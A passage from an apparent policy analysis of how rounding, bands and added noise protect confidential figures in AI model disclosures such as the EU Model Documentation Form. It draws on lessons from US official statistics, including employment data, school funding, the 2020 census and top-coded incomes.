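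A neighbour function ψ must be continuous, increasing and concave, and ψ(eˣ) must be convex. Concavity ensures that the interval never gets narrower as the value grows, while the convexity of ψ(eˣ) ensures that it never gets wider as a percentage of the value. The logarithm keeps the percentage constant, ψ(x) = x keeps the absolute width constant, and the square root lies between them. Webb and colleagues give an example that breaks the convexity condition. The published figure reveals that one firm has five employees but leaves an uncertainty of about 330 either way for a firm of 640.

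The last parameter, μ, limits how well any test can tell two neighbours apart. Suppose a rival wants to know whether a firm has 36 employees or 42, and uses a test that wrongly answers "42" with probability α when the truth is 36. The probability that the test correctly answers "42" when that is the truth is then at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z. The rival's task is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is centred on 0 or on μ. If μ is 0, the rival can only guess. If the rival accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly answering "42", its chance of correctly answering "42" is at most 26 percent if μ is 1, and 64 percent if μ is 2. This limit holds for any test based on the published figures. It is looser for values further apart, because μ is three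 times as large for two values that differ by three times γ.

To provide this guarantee, an agency can add noise with a standard deviation of γ/μ to the square root of each count. With γ at 0.5 and μ at 1, it might publish 6.3 for the firm with 36 employees, whose true square root is 6. A reader squares 6.3 to get 39.69, then subtracts (γ/μ)², or 0.25, because squaring a noisy number gives too high an answer on average. This gives an estimate of 39.4 employees.

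Webb and colleagues prefer the square root because it matches the errors a rival would make when estimating by other means. The logarithm seems better for AI models by the same reasoning. The prediction interval in Li's method spans the same factor for small and large models, so a rival's uncertainty grows in proportion to the model's size. For the invented developer, a matching interval would run from about 133 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters, much wider than the EU band.

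### What a band guarantees

A band hides the difference between two values only when both fall inside it. Every developer whose model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters ticks the same box, so a reader who has only the form cannot tell 101 billion from 499 billion. For those two values, the band protects as well as a μ of zero. But developers with 499 and 501 billion parameters always tick different boxes, so no finite μ describes the band's protection for that pair.

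A value near the edge of a band is exposed. If a rival has estimated that a model has 450 to 600 billion parameters, and the developer reports 100 to 500 billion, the rival can narrow the count to between 450 and 500 billion. Changes over time can expose the value even to a rival with no estimate. Suppose a developer reports the band of 100 to 500 billion for a model with 490 billion parameters, then announces a successor that is 5 percent larger and reports it in the band of 500 billion to 1 trillion. The first model must have had between about 476 billion (500 billion divided by 1.05) and 500 billion parameters.

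The amount of protection also depends on where a value falls. On the EU form, the band from 100 to 500 billion spans a factor of five, while the bands on either side span only a factor of two. Rounding is similarly uneven. A count reported as 2×10¹³ tokens, to one significant figure, could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5×10¹³, and the upper limit is 67 percent above the lower. A count reported as 9×10¹³ could be anywhere from 8.5 to 9.5×10¹³, a difference of only 12 percent.

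Noise protects a value equally well wherever the band edges would have been, but it creates the problems with truthful reporting that made bands the better choice for a single company's legal answer. A regulator that uses bands has to check how much each one hides, which depends on what other information the reader has.

### Recovering the hidden figures from the EU form

Composition means combining several protected releases to recover what each alone would hide. US employment statistics are vulnerable to it because 54 bodies, including the states and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, own parts of the data and can publish them separately. Webb and colleagues warn that a reader could combine the federal tables with one state's tables to undo the protection of firms in another state.

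A reader can do this with a single document, the EU's Model Documentation Form. Suppose the invented developer fills in the form with the minimum precision, and a national authority obtains every item in the form's column for national authorities. The authority sees a band of 100 to 500 billion parameters, 2×10¹³ tokens of training data, and training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, though the actual compute could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

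It also sees the inference compute, which is the number of operations the trained model uses for a stated task. Producing or reading text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because the computer no longer works out corrections to the parameters. If the task is to generate 100,000 tokens, the developer reports

2 × 4.0×10¹¹ × 10⁵ = 8.0×10¹⁶ FLOP

The authority can divide this figure by 200,000 to get 400 billion parameters. Since the developer rounded to two significant figures, the true value is between 7.95×10¹⁶ and 8.05×10¹⁶, and the parameter count is between 397.5 and 402.5 billion. This narrows the range from the band's 400 billion parameters to 5 billion.

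The drafters included inference compute because the AI Act requires information about a model's energy consumption. In a footnote to the form, Oliver and Bommasani explain that energy use during inference depends on more than the model, so they limited the item to information "depending only on the model". The resulting figure is almost proportional to the parameter count, which the same form gives only as a band.

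The authority can now improve on the figure for training compute. The token count of 2×10¹³ could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5×10¹³ before rounding. For 400 billion parameters, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token then gives 3.6 to 6.0×10²⁵ FLOP, assuming the developer used each token once. The authority may be able to check that assumption, because it also receives a description of the training process, and the form's sample answer gives the number of passes over the data.

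Energy use, which the developer must report to two significant figures, narrows the range again if the reader knows how efficient the hardware was. Suppose each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieves 40 percent of that during training, and draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling. It then performs 4×10¹¹ operations per joule. If the developer reports 3.0×10⁴ megawatt-hours, or 1.08×10¹⁴ joules, the training run used about 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP. Rounding in the energy figure leaves a range of about 4.2 to 4.4×10²⁵.

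| Quantity | From its own line on the form | With inference compute | With energy and known efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 to 500 billion | 397.5 to 402.5 billion | 397.5 to 402.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 to 25 trillion | 15 to 25 trillion | 17.6 to 18.4 trillion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 1 to 10×10²⁵ | 3.6 to 6.0×10²⁵ | 4.2 to 4.4×10²⁵ |

The last column nearly reproduces the figures meant only for the AI Office. The authority could even estimate how many chips the developer used, which the form doesn't record. The energy figure implies 1.25 million days of work by a single chip, so if the developer reports a training time of one to three months, it must have used roughly 14,000 to 42,000 chips.

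The energy figure adds more the better the reader knows the hardware. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a range of 38 to 43 percent of peak speed for training Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Using that range instead of exactly 40 percent, the authority would get 4.0 to 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP. If its estimate of overall efficiency could be off by 30 percent either way, it would get 3.0 to 5.7×10²⁵ FLOP, which is barely better than the range without the energy figure.

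However, the developer might supply the missing efficiency itself. It must describe how it measured or estimated both energy and compute, and national authorities receive both descriptions. It is also allowed to estimate the energy from the computing resources it used. If it explains that estimate in full, a reader can work backward from the energy figure to the computing resources.

A rival would first have to obtain the form. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges authorities to keep the information confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. The limits on what each request may cover might also prevent an authority from ever holding all five figures. The coarse column limits the damage if confidentiality fails, but it does little for an authority that has obtained the inference and energy figures along with the rest.

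### Where the reconstruction goes wrong

For a mixture-of-experts model, inference compute reveals the number of active parameters, not the total. The training calculation still works because it also depends on the active count. But if both counts fell in the same band, a reader could seriously underestimate the model's size. For example, if a model had 400 billion parameters, of which 150 billion were active, a reader who assumed it was dense would conclude that it had 150 billion in total. The developer's short description of the architecture might prevent this mistake. Outside tests could also help, since Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's factual knowledge tracks its total parameter count more closely than its active count.

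The rule of 2 operations per parameter per token also leaves out some of the operations in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. These operations increase with the length of the text. If the invented model has 120 layers and represents each token by 16,000 numbers, attention adds about 4 × 120 × 16,000, or 7.7 million, operations for each earlier token. If the developer generates the 100,000 tokens as a hundred separate texts, the average token has 500 before it, and attention adds about 0.5 percent to the rule's estimate. If it generates them as one continuous text, the average token has 50,000 before it, and attention adds 48 percent.

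The developer would then report 1.2×10¹⁷ FLOP, and a reader who ignored attention would calculate 600 billion parameters. That is outside the reported band, so the reader would at least notice the error. To correct it, the reader would need to know the length of the texts and something about the architecture.

Post-training, the work done on a model after the initial training run, causes a different error. If the developer spent another 2×10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 6.3×10²⁵, above the range of 3.6 to 6.0×10²⁵ that the authority calculated from parameters and tokens. The energy figure might reveal the extra computation. But chips usually run less efficiently when they generate answers one token at a time, as they do in reinforcement learning, so a reader who assumed the efficiency of the initial training run would underestimate the extra computation.

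These errors can be small in practice. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The reported figure is 6.74×10²⁴, 7 percent higher than this estimate.

The calculation from energy use is much less accurate. The developers estimated energy use at about 5 gigawatt-hours, at 560 watts per chip module. A reader who assumed the same peak speed and 40 percent utilisation as before would get 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the reported compute. The energy estimate apparently covers more than the training run's 6 million or so chip-hours, which would use only 3.4 gigawatt-hours at 560 watts. The reported compute also implies that the chips ran at about 31 percent of their peak speed, rather than the assumed 40 percent.

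What a developer counts as training can change the energy figure even more. The developers made the successor by training the existing model further. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million chip-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours for the logged training, which leaves out post-training, evaluation, trial runs and time when the chips stood idle. The whole project had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, or about 5 gigawatt-hours. If a report doesn't describe what its energy figure covers, a reader could misjudge the compute by a factor of more than four.

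Inference compute therefore looks like a more serious leak than energy. If the developer describes the task properly, a reader can correct for attention and get an estimate accurate to a few percent for a dense model. To get similar accuracy from the energy figure, the reader would need to know the hardware and how the energy was accounted for.

### Setting precision for the whole form

To keep the parameter band meaningful, the drafters would have to coarsen the other lines to match it. Suppose the invented developer reported inference compute only as a power of ten. A reported figure of 10¹⁶ would cover 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which corresponds to 50 to 500 billion parameters for a 100,000-token task. That range contains the whole band of 100 to 500 billion, so the reader would learn nothing new about the model's size.

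The energy figure could still undo this. Even if it is rounded to one significant figure, such as 3×10⁴ megawatt-hours, a reader who knows the hardware's efficiency can calculate that training used 3.6 to 5.0×10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the lower limit by six times the largest possible token count gives at least 240 billion parameters, which rules out a third of the band. If the developer reported energy as a power of ten too, the full band would remain possible. But the authority could then no longer tell a training run that used 15 gigawatt-hours from one that used 90, which may be what it wanted to know. It's hard to see how the drafters could protect the parameter count and also give national authorities useful energy figures in one column.

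Successive reports cause the same problem even when every entry is coarse. Suppose the invented developer trains two later models and tells its customers that they used 40 and 90 percent more text than the original. Their true token counts are 25.2 and 34.2 trillion, and the developer reports both as 3×10¹³, which covers anything from 25 to 35 trillion. The original therefore used at least 17.9 trillion tokens (25/1.4) and at most 18.4 trillion (35/1.9), whereas its own report left a range of 15 to 25 trillion. Under the Code, providers also keep superseded versions of the documentation until ten years after a model's release, so a single breach could expose several versions.

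Jarmin and colleagues criticise statistical agencies for a "release and forget" approach, in which staff judge each publication separately. They also point out that, mathematically, no method can stop a reader from reconstructing the confidential data if the published data can accurately answer an unlimited number of different questions.

With noise, an agency can at least calculate the combined risk in advance. Webb and colleagues prove that several releases with parameters μ₁, μ₂ and so on together have a parameter of at most

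√(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

if all of them use the same neighbour function and distances. Four yearly reports with μ at 1 add up to a μ of 2. For a rival that accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, this raises the greatest possible chance of detection from 26 to 64 percent. An agency that wanted to keep the total at 1 could set each report to 0.5. If two publishers use different neighbour functions, the combined guarantee covers only values that fall within both of their uncertainty intervals.

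Bands and rounded figures have no such formula. Someone has to work through the combinations, as in the examples above, and include whatever the developer has published voluntarily in blog posts and technical reports. If the drafters later add a line to the form, they will have to recheck the existing ones.

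## What protecting confidential figures has cost in official statistics

Coarsening more of a form protects the developer better but makes the form less useful to readers. Statisticians weigh the two effects with a risk-utility curve, which plots disclosure risk against utility for the available ways of publishing the same data. Utility is how well a published figure serves the decision or analysis it was published for. Researchers have measured parts of this trade-off on real data, in a few cases with access to the confidential originals.

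### Plotting risk against utility

*Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) plots utility on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis. Each way of publishing the data is a point on the plot, and adding increasing amounts of noise traces out a curve. In the main example, a legitimate user wants to estimate the average of the data, while a snooper wants to estimate the value in one record. Utility is one divided by the user's mean squared error, and risk is one divided by the snooper's, so higher values mean more accurate estimates.

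If there are n records with variance σ², and the agency adds noise with variance λ² to each, then

utility = n / (σ² + λ²)

A snooper who can tell which published record belongs to the target simply reads off its noisy value, so that

risk = 1 / λ²

A snooper who can't tell has to fall back on the average of all the published values. For a target at a typical distance from that average,

risk = n / ((n + 1)σ² + λ²)

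With 200 records and a variance of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Noise variance | Utility | Risk if the snooper can find the record | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Unlimited | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 20 | 0.995 |
| 0.21 | 165 | 4.8 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.990 |

Adding noise with a variance of 0.21 reduces the data's utility to the user by about a sixth, but it limits what a snooper can learn from a record whose owner is known. If the snooper can't find the record, the same noise adds almost no protection, and Duncan and colleagues conclude that the agency could then publish the data unaltered. An AI developer is in the first situation, because its report carries its name.

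Beyond some point, extra noise makes data much less useful but adds little protection. Duncan and colleagues plotted results from an earlier experiment on the 1993 Annual Housing Survey, in which two statisticians added noise to 64,998 records and then tried to pick out 771 unusual ones with matching software. As the noise grew, utility fell from nearly 1 to 0.81 and finally to 0.1, on a scale where 1 means no loss. The share of records that the software matched correctly fell much less, staying between 10 and 17 percent. The statisticians deliberately made the test severe by assuming a snooper who had the original data to match against and by choosing targets that stood out.

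One method dominates another if it is better on utility or risk and no worse on the other. Suppose swapping and noise both let a snooper identify 12 percent of the records, but swapping keeps 70 percent of the utility and noise keeps 80 percent. No agency would then have a reason to choose swapping. If the risk-utility curves for two methods cross, neither dominates, and the better choice depends on how much risk the agency will accept.

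In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) treat the same problem as one of production. They plot accuracy against privacy loss, measured by the ε of differential privacy. Their production frontier shows the greatest accuracy an agency can reach at each level of privacy loss, given its data and the methods it knows. A dominated method lies below the frontier.

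As privacy loss (ε) rises, accuracy improves quickly at first and then more slowly. In the textbook method for protecting a single count, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the typical error from 14 people to about 3, while raising it from 1 to 1.4 cuts it only from 1.4 to 1.0. The agency should allow more privacy loss until the accuracy gained from a little more equals the accuracy people would require in return. Abowd and Schmutte stress that computer science can describe this trade-off but can't determine the best point on it, because that depends on how much people value privacy and accuracy. They say too little is known about either.

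Bands and rounded figures don't appear on this frontier because no finite ε describes their protection, just as no finite μ does. To compare coarsening with noise, researchers have to measure risk in some other way or hold it roughly constant and compare only utility.

### What the employment census loses

The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages covers more than 10 million US workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles about 3.6 million figures from it each quarter but suppresses some 60 percent of them, according to Webb and colleagues.

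How much harm suppression does depends on what the reader wants to know. Cohen and Li (2006), in *A Comparison of Data Utility between Publishing Cell Estimates as Fixed Intervals*, examined the tables for several large industries in one medium-sized state. Suppression removed 9,979 of 16,878 figures, or 59 percent, but those figures accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the jobs. The loss would matter little to someone who follows national employment, but a city planner who cares as much about small industries as large ones would lose more than half of the table.

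Cohen and Li, who worked at the Bureau, then used Maryland data from early 2004 to compare suppression with two alternatives. One replaced each hidden figure with a band, such as 0–19 or 20–99 employees. The other multiplied every workplace's figures by a random factor. They scored each method by the percentage gap between the true figure and a reader's estimate, using the midpoint when the reader had only a range. The random factors preserved far more information than suppression did, and the bands preserved only slightly more.

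Bands did poorly partly because a skilled reader can already work out limits for a suppressed figure from the totals around it. A snooper can also combine published bands with the totals to narrow down other figures, so the agency has to band additional figures that it could otherwise have published exactly. In a sample table from the study, the version with suppression shows that a small branch of retail in one county has 35 employees, while the banded version shows only 20–99.

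The scoring method also penalizes bands. If an industry has 3 employees in a county and the table gives 0–19, the middle of the band is 9.5, which is 217 percent too high. The study counts a suppressed figure as a 100 percent loss for a reader who doesn't try to estimate it, so by that measure the reader would be better off with a blank. But a reader can learn from the band, and not from a blank, that the industry employs fewer than 20 people. An overseer checking a developer against a legal threshold needs this kind of information, so the Maryland ranking shouldn't count for much there.

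Webb and colleagues had a rare chance to test their noise methods on the confidential employment data, for one state and quarter that they may not name. They tried one version in which the noise in a published figure grows with the total for the group of workplaces, and another in which it grows with the largest workplace in the group. They used the noisy figures to build artificial workplace records, added those up, and compared the results with the true figures.

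| Employment figure | Median error when noise follows the group's total | Median error when noise follows the largest workplace |
|---|---|---|
| State total | −6,198 | −118 |
| State, by broad industry | −293 | −48 |
| State, by detailed industry | −9 | −1 |
| County total | −252 | −11 |
| County, by broad industry | −18 | −4 |
| County, by detailed industry | −1 | −1 |

Under either version, only the figures for the smallest groups were off by more than 3 percent, and those are the groups that most need protection. County totals were on average more than 4,000 jobs too low under both versions. That is hard to reconcile with a state total only 118 jobs too low under one of them, since the counties should add up to the state, so the medians are probably a safer guide than the averages.

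The accuracy came with some loss of protection. The μ for the whole release, which covered three months of employment, was about 2.28. A rival that accepted a 5 percent chance of a false alarm could therefore distinguish two neighbouring values up to 74 percent of the time. To reach a μ of 1, an agency would have to more than double the noise. The researchers didn't score suppression on the same data, so their results show that noise can produce a complete and fairly accurate table, but not how much better that table is than the present one at equal risk.

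In tests on artificial data for New Jersey and Rhode Island, each version was better for some figures. Noise based on the largest workplace was much better for statewide employment, where no single employer matters much. Noise based on the group's total was clearly better for total wages by industry, apparently because one employer often pays a large share of an industry's wages. Ordinary differential privacy made the figures close to useless, as the researchers had predicted. Compute is even more concentrated among AI developers than wages are among these employers. In the earlier example of five developers, one accounted for 60 of the 96 units.

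### School funding and the errors already in the data

Official figures are already uncertain before an agency adds noise to them. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (2022), Steed, Liu, Wu and Acquisti compared the existing error with the error from added noise in Title I, a US federal programme that funds school districts partly according to how many poor children live there. The Census Bureau's estimates of how many there are can be far from the true number.

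The researchers treated the official estimates as the truth, simulated 1,000 alternative sets with errors of the size the Bureau considers possible, and calculated how much money districts would lose from the errors. They then repeated the exercise with differential privacy noise added at an ε of 0.1, which is strong protection. Districts lost $1.058 billion in entitlements from data error alone and $1.109 billion, less than 5 percent more, with the noise added.

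In *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, Cui, Gong and colleagues objected that Steed and colleagues had centred their simulated numbers on the published estimates. A district with an unusually high estimate probably owes some of that to an upward error, so its true number is likely to be closer to the norm, and the simulation didn't correct for this. Statisticians have known since the 1950s that pulling estimates of many quantities towards a common value reduces their total error. Cui, Gong and colleagues added that the simulation's assumptions contradict each other. The simulation treats the estimates as scattered around the truth and the truth as scattered around the estimates, which would require each to vary more than the other.

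Cui and colleagues repeated the calculation with two models that pull the estimates inward, named after the statisticians who developed them.

| Model | Loss from data error | Loss with privacy noise as well | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | $1.058 billion | $1.109 billion | 4.8% |
| Hudson–Berger | $1.060 billion | $1.110 billion | 4.7% |
| Morris–Lysy | $2.385 billion | $2.429 billion | 1.8% |

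The choice of model can more than double the estimated damage from data error, but it hardly changes the estimate for noise, which stays between $44 million and $51 million. The standard errors on the individual totals are $31 million to $44 million, so the percentages are best read as "a few percent". The main finding holds despite the criticism, and it is stronger under the Morris–Lysy model. Cui and colleagues themselves credit the study with showing that data users' distrust of privacy noise may be misplaced, since errors from sampling, non-response and editing may matter more.

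The same comparison applies to an AI developer. The Apertus 1.5 example showed that a developer's choice of what to count can change its energy figure more than fourfold. If a form leaves that choice open, rounding the figure to one digit does little further harm, so a regulator would gain more by defining more tightly what to count than by asking for a second digit.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

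A small average error can still matter if it falls unevenly or if the law relies on exact numbers, and critics of the 2020 US census argued that both were true. *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* (McCartan, Simko and Imai, 2023) describes the two steps the Census Bureau took to protect the detailed counts. For each state, county and smaller area down to the block, the Bureau first produced eleven sets of counts, the most detailed with 2,016 entries, and added random noise to every entry. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative, the smaller areas added up to the larger ones, and each state's population was exact.

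The adjustment introduced biases that the noise alone would not have caused. Suppose a thousand blocks are empty and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. About half of the blocks will have negative counts. If the Bureau raises those to zero and leaves the rest alone, the empty blocks will appear to have an average of 1.2 residents each, or 1,200 in total. Since the state total can't change, the Bureau has to subtract those 1,200 people from inhabited blocks. The real adjustment was more elaborate, but McCartan and colleagues confirm that it inflated the average population of some empty areas. Columbia Gorge News likewise reports that the noise tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones.

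Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) defend their earlier study of how the Census Bureau's new confidentiality method affected voting districts in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*. US courts require districts to have nearly equal populations, and sometimes decide cases on small differences. Using trial data the Bureau released in April 2021, the researchers compared the new method with the swapping used for 2010. They found that the new method could in effect loosen a limit on population differences fivefold or more, so districts that appeared to meet a 0.1 percent limit might actually differ by 0.5 percent. The errors were also larger in racially diverse areas, and fell more heavily on minority groups and Democratic voters.

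Other researchers, including danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, replied that the comparison wrongly treated the 2010 figures as the truth. The Bureau had swapped households between areas before publishing those figures, and every census misses people. The Bureau estimates that the 2020 count missed 3.3 percent of the Black population and 5 percent of the Hispanic population.

Kenny and colleagues have a good answer for district sizes. The Bureau swapped only households with the same numbers of adults and children, so each block's published total and voting-age populations in 2010 matched the Bureau's confidential figures. Swapping did alter the race figures, so for those they argue instead that a study of a policy change needs only the old policy's results for comparison, not the true figures. They also point out that courts and mapmakers use the published counts as they stand, and they knew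 of no redistricting case after 2020 in which anyone had allowed for the noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the risk. The Bureau wanted above all to protect people's answers about their race. Kenny and colleagues found that a standard method for guessing a person's race from surname and address worked just as well with the new data as with the old. They regard this as a disclosure risk that the noise failed to reduce. A group of differential privacy researchers disputed this, because under differential privacy a guess doesn't count as a leak if it would be equally good had the person never answered the census. The two sides were in effect using different definitions of risk, the vertical axis of the risk-utility curve, so more data on redistricting would not have settled the disagreement.

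Some of the complaints led to improvements. The Bureau changed the system after the trial data, so the April results don't describe the final census, and Kenny and colleagues admit that some of the language in their first draft was too strong. After an open letter, a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit, the Bureau also began releasing the noisy, unadjusted counts in 2023. Researchers can use these to correct for the biases, though McCartan and colleagues had to work out parts of the file's format by trial and error. Anyone who designs a protected disclosure for AI could publish the noisy, unadjusted version from the start, with instructions.

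### A government that chose coarsening

Political opponents took the criticism much further. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction", as quoted in Columbia Gorge News. On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department banned noise in all new publications of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method for everything the two agencies publish. They may suppress a figure only when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat the statistic's purpose.

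The order amounts to a large test of how far coarsening can replace other methods, and the early signs are poor for detailed data. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators report hiring and pay by industry, place and type of worker. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) cites a Census Bureau simulation in which only 10 percent of the data now in that series could be released without noise. The APDU, an association of data users, opposes the ban. Its *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) reports that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed the one-year results of its main household survey, and warns that schools planning for each year of age may get only five- or ten-year age groups.

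The agencies present the change more favourably. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) concedes that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups, but says the Bureau expects the public to place more trust in figures without noise. The Bureau plans to release a trial version of the 2030 census tables in mid-2027. The Bureau of Economic Analysis says it had been about to adopt noise, switched to aggregation and rounding, and can now publish more data. It doesn't specify what it is comparing against. If it means more than under suppression, the claim fits the Maryland results, in which bands were slightly better than suppression and noise was much better than either.

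In *A New Threat to Economic Data*, Goldschlag shares the government's wish for more precise figures. He worked at the Census Bureau for nearly 17 years and thinks that statistical agencies often hold back more than the law requires. But he expects the ban on adding noise to make published figures less precise. If a county has 20 breweries, the Bureau can add noise and still publish a county total close to the true one. Without noise, it might publish brewery jobs only for the whole state, which is no help to someone who wants to open a brewery in that county.

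Coarsened totals can also fail to protect anyone. *An American privacy emergency*, by Dwork and six co-signatories, gives the example of a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect individual firms, the agency publishes only totals for pairs of firms: by town, by line of business, and for the two publicly owned firms (the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler). Suppose the two breweries together have 80 employees, the two publicly owned firms have 38, and the two South Bend firms have 58. Adding the first two totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting 58 leaves 60, which is twice the North Bend brewery's workforce, so it has 30 employees. The other three firms' workforces can then be found by subtraction from the published totals.

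A regulator that published AI compute by region, by model type and by whether the developer releases its weights could easily have the same problem. There are so few developers that each group might contain only two or three.

### What top-coding did to income statistics

The census and employment tables lose detail mainly about small groups, while top-coding removes detail about the highest values. The US Current Population Survey asks households about their income, and for many years the Census Bureau replaced each amount above a cut-off with the cut-off itself in the public file. Ten invented incomes show the effect on measured inequality. In thousands of dollars, they are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100, 150 and 400, and the agency top-codes at 100.

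| What the agency publishes for the two highest incomes | Share of income going to the top two | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The true values, 150 and 400 | 55% | 0.47 |
| The cut-off, 100 and 100 | 31% | 0.25 |
| Their average, 275 and 275 | 55% | 0.44 |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, towards 1, when one person has everything. Top-coding nearly halves it here. Publishing the average of the incomes above the cut-off restores all of the top two earners' share and most of the Gini coefficient. Only the difference between those two earners' incomes is still missing.

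Larrimore, Burkhauser, Feng and Zayatz applied this repair to the real survey in *Consistent Cell Means for Topcoded Incomes in the Public Use March CPS* (2008). They used the Bureau's internal records to calculate the average of the amounts above the cut-off for each type of income and each year since 1976, and published the results. With these averages filled in, the public file closely matched the internal one in mean income and inequality. The Bureau had begun to supply such averages in the 1990s, but only for new data, so an analyst who used the public files without correction would have seen inequality jump in the year the method changed. The same could happen with AI disclosures if a regulator redrew its bands and readers mistook the effect for a real trend.

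### How much of this carries over to AI

In all of these cases, the honest user wanted an aggregate figure, such as a county's employment or a country's inequality, while the snooper wanted one firm's payroll or one person's income. An agency can therefore blur individual records while keeping the aggregates accurate, and some methods can be better than others at both.

An AI overseer usually wants the individual record. The AI Office has to know how much compute a named developer used, which is also what the developer's rivals want to know. In the terms of Duncan and colleagues, the overseer's utility is now 1/λ², the same as the disclosure risk from a rival. The two stay equal however much noise the developer adds, so the curve becomes a straight line on which no amount of noise is better than any other. The same holds for a band if both readers want the best estimate of the number. To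 help the overseer more than the rival, a regulator has to give them different figures or ask a question whose answer matters only to the overseer, such as whether the developer has crossed a threshold.

Industry totals are closer to ordinary statistics, but there are too few developers for errors to cancel. If 10,000 firms of equal size each multiply their figure by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the total is typically off by 0.1 percent. For the five developers with 60, 30, 3, 2 and 1 units of compute, the same noise typically puts the total off by 7 percent, mostly because of the largest developer's error. The good results for noise in the employment census depend on having thousands of employers in a state, so they wouldn't hold for AI developers.

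The repair for top-coding, publishing the average of the top band, fails for the same reason. The highest parameter band on the EU form starts at 1 trillion. Suppose it contains three models, with 1.1, 2 and 6 trillion parameters, and a regulator publishes their average of about 3.03 trillion. Researchers could then estimate the size of the field as a whole. But the developer of the 2-trillion model could multiply the average by three to get about 9.1 trillion, subtract its own 2 trillion and at least 1 trillion for the smallest model, and learn that its largest rival has at most 6.1 trillion. A member of the public worried about the most powerful model would see only the average. This matters more than economists not knowing the richest person's exact income, because the largest model may be the one that most needs oversight.

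Official statistics also depend on compulsory answers. Abowd and Schmutte base their model on the fact that people and firms must take part, so the agency holds the complete data and decides how much to release. In AI, developers make much of that decision. Under California's AB 2013, a developer chooses its own range for the number of data points, and it will naturally consider its own interests rather than society's.

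Researchers could measure how much suppression, noise and top-coding reduced the usefulness of official data because statistical agencies let them compare it with the exact figures. Webb and colleagues had an agreement with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Larrimore and colleagues used the Census Bureau's internal files. Outsiders have no such benchmark for closed AI models, but the AI Office could provide one because it can request more exact figures. It could coarsen those figures as the form does for national authorities, attempt the authorities' tasks with both versions, and report how often the answers differ.

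## Training compute: what rounding costs an overseer

If the AI Office attempted the same task with exact and with coarsened figures, as suggested above, it could count how many answers got worse. The overseer's loss is the share of extra wrong decisions that an overseer makes because it sees the coarse figure:

loss = share wrong with the coarse figure − share wrong with the exact figure

Both shares assume that the overseer makes the best use of the information it has. If overlooking a dangerous model is worse than inspecting a harmless one, the overseer can give the first mistake more weight.

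Rounding never helps an overseer who acts alone. An official who knows that a model took 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP to train can always round that to 4×10²⁵ herself and make the same decision she would have made if given only the rounded figure. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. If someone could produce report B from report A by merging values or adding noise, without looking at the true value again, then A is at least as good as B for every decision, whatever the reader believed beforehand and however the reader weighs mistakes. Blackwell also proved the reverse, that if nobody could produce B from A in this way, B is better for some decision.

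The theorem leaves out how other people react. A rival may obtain an exact figure, and a developer may refuse to give one where the law lets it choose. Any case for coarse reporting has to rest on such reactions, because rounding a figure doesn't help the overseer decide.

### Edges matter more than width

Suppose models' training compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so that a third of the models fall within each factor of ten. An official must decide which models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

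If developers round to the nearest power of ten on that scale, every model from about 3.2×10²⁴ to 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP appears as 10²⁵. These are a third of all models, and half of them lie on each side of the threshold. Whether the official counts the group as above or below the threshold, she misclassifies half of it, or about 17 percent of all models. If developers instead report equally wide bands that run from one power of ten to the next, she makes no mistakes, because the threshold falls on the edge of a band.

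| What developers report | Models that look the same as one at the threshold | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest power of ten, on a logarithmic scale | 3.2×10²⁴ to 3.2×10²⁵ | 16.7% |
| Nearest power of ten, on an ordinary scale | 5.5×10²⁴ to 5.5×10²⁵ | 8.7% |
| One significant figure | 9.5×10²⁴ to 1.5×10²⁵ | 0.7% |
| Two significant figures | 9.95×10²⁴ to 1.05×10²⁵ | 0.07% |
| Bands with edges at powers of ten | None on the other side | 0% |

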